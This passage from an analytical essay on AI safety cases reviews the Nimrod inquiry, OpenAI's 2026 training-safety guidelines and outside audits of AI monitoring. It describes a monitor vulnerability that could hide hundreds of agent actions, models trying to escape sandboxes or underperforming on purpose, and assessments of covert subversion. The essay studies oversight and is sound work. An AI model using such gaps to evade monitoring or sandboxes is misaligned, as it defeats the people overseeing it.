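Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. A theory about testing has to connect a measured claim, such as "The judge reported no outside write in 10,000 runs", to a useful claim, such as "The agent rarely writes outside its workspace". They write that such theories are missing for AI systems.

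Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument makes the safety argument easier to read, but readers can also more easily skip the doubts. The engineers recorded in the confidence argument that they never tested the judge on links, but a manager who reads only the main diagram would see just a small square.

### Language models as a source of doubts

An author can record only the defeaters (reasons a claim might fail) that somebody has thought of. In 2024 Usman Gohar and colleagues proposed CoDefeater, a method in which a language model reads the claims in a case and suggests defeaters. In initial trials on two systems, the models found defeaters that experts had already recorded, as well as plausible new ones.

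Recovering known defeaters is an encouraging result, but it doesn't measure how many doubts everyone missed. The company could estimate this by having its engineers and a model work separately. Suppose the engineers list 20 credible defeaters and the model lists 15, of which 12 appear on both lists. The model found 12 of the engineers' 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all defeaters, its 15 imply a total of

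15 / 0.6 = 25.

The two lists together contain 23, so about two are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate assumes that the engineers and the model find defeaters independently. But a language model has learned from documents that engineers wrote, so both will tend to find the familiar defeaters and overlook the strange ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and the true number of missing defeaters is higher than two. The model will also suggest implausible defeaters, which somebody has to read and reject.

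### When reviewers approve a bad case

In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence and completed it the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel reaching a hot-air duct. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but the ministry still accepted the case. QinetiQ supported it without checking the work properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

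Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format of assurance arguments encourages confirmation bias. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and give too little weight to evidence that it is not. Leveson would have them look for ways the system could cause harm.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias affects every method of assurance, including compliance with a list of rules, and that a written argument at least shows critics which step to attack. They add that established guidance already requires hazard analysis and a search for contrary evidence, and that the Nimrod safety case did this badly. The last point is true, but a method that busy people often apply badly is still a problem for anyone who depends on it.

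Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree with Leveson's diagnosis. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, and recommend looking for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and writing counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. This seems most likely to help when the person looking for defeaters gains nothing from the system's approval. An engineer who has to list doubts about her own design a week before launch can easily choose ones she knows how to answer.

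Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues later recommended that reviewers of AI systems examine a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defense authorities had considered risk cases and rejected them. The objection doesn't settle whether the two documents would work well together, which Haddon-Cave did not propose.

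### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI developers are now adopting safety cases in response to their own accidents. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

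OpenAI's guidelines for frontier AI training safety rely on many unverified tools. The sources are The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

| Purpose | Tool that OpenAI would rely on | Check on that tool |
|---|---|---|
| Remove training tasks that reward cheating | AI agents that review the data | people who review it by hand |
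| Measure the model's alignment | tests | tracking whether the model recognizes them, with thresholds that block the run |
| Keep the model contained | sandboxes | attacks by versions of the model saved during training |
| Catch bad actions during the run | a live monitor | records that nobody can alter, for later investigation |
| Approve the run | a written safety case | several senior reviewers, each with a veto |

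If a model testing the sandbox tries to break out and fails, either the sandbox is strong or the model did not try its hardest. OpenAI therefore needs separate evidence that the model made a real effort, and that evidence would probably come from the tests and the monitor.

IT之家 reports a proposal that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. If the coding agent's judge proved unreliable, a company with these records could find every conclusion that depended on it.

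The guidelines also provide for dissent. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI newsletter writer thezvi, lists pre-mortems among them, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. A priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time should pause the run, and managers should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Recording such attempts would also help engineers, who would otherwise have few real examples for testing a monitor.

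Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also wrote that the Hugging Face attack had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that it now monitors models in most settings. The reviewers all belong to OpenAI or its foundation, and the company decides what evidence they see.

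### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers have borrowed enough from older industries to justify using the name "safety case". The usual reason for adopting safety cases is that they have worked in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record does not support the AI version if developers leave out the methods those industries used.

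A published template omits a step in its argument. It rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. An assurance claim point could not repair this, because the template states no reasoning for a confidence argument to support.

Another problem is that safety cases for AI pay too little attention to how developers built the system. Engineers test aircraft engines by firing birds into them, but the safety case for an engine also depends on years of design decisions. Feakins and colleagues criticize a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organization and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a sound organization becomes more important as systems become more capable and harder to understand. A safety case that leaves out how the system was developed can become "paper safety",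 a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

OpenAI's guidelines answer part of this criticism because they apply during training and give managers a reason to change course. But The Indian Express notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a system's life into separate cases, since a decision in one stage can create a hazard in another.

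Bloomfield and Rushby say AI assurance can go wrong if developers address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public. They compare AI practice with an eight-step process from aviation, which includes describing the environment, finding hazards, checking that the safety requirements cover those hazards, and verifying the finished system.

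Verification has an excellent record in aviation, although engineers mostly use ordinary reviews and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to the requirements and the steps that produce them, as Rushby had already done in 2015. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, the designers of an automatic control system had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. People who put most of their effort into a better proof checker risk missing such failures. Even the guaranteed safe AI program, with its world model, specification and verifier, covers only three of the eight steps that Bloomfield and Rushby list.

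Bloomfield and Rushby judge that red-teaming and other black-box tests deliver "very low confidence". They also found no corporate or national framework that discussed building a system around a weakly assured component, for instance by adding a simple, well-verified guard. Developers instead adjusted the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. This criticism is partly out of date, since OpenAI's 2026 posts describe several layers of protection. However, some of those layers are AI systems, which may fail together.

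### Outside reviewers and the tools they use

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess the danger its models pose. In its pilot report of October 2025, it examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The argument depended on audits of the model's behavior, on monitoring, and on the model's limited ability to plan without writing its reasoning down. METR and a separate team at Anthropic reviewed the report. METR could examine the reasoning and ask for more evidence, but much of that evidence came from Anthropic's own instruments.

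In the summer of 2026, outside reviewers went further and tested OpenAI's monitoring system themselves. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. A safety case that cited the monitor's clean record would have had a serious defeater that OpenAI had not found.

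OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack also depended on AI tools. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers spent six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material to read. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers deserve credit for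 disclosing this, but an ISO 26262 assessor would still ask how they would have noticed if an agent had left something out.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

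| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI approves the employees it may interview |
| METR | misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | the first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
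| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's work is the closest to tool qualification, because it examines the tests themselves. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

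If subversive reasoning could go undetected, clean tests and a clean record of internal use would show little. The claim about detection therefore serves as a confidence argument for the claims about testing and use. Apollo will see behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but to estimate how many cases the monitors miss, it would need examples found by some other method, or models trained to subvert on purpose.

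Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with employees because employees can point out an assessor's blind spots. thezvi adds that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to interview more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

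Apollo's terms give readers some protection. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers can at least see where the argument lacks support.

Governments have begun to ask for outside checks too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its new program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its controls. In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have outside auditors assess their controls and monitors, and should place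 canaries (a kind of tripwire) where an agent would touch them only if it had gone out of bounds. A canary gives the auditor evidence that does not depend on an AI judge's opinion.

Even when the law requires a developer to undergo an audit, as Illinois's SB 315 does, the result depends on who selects the auditor, what the auditor may see, and how reliable the auditor's tools are. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and its reviewers could have found the open hazards by reading the file. But an auditor of an AI system may read every file and still miss a fault that the monitor never recorded. Regulators could test for this by having a third party plant known faults in the audited systems, then publishing how many the auditors find.
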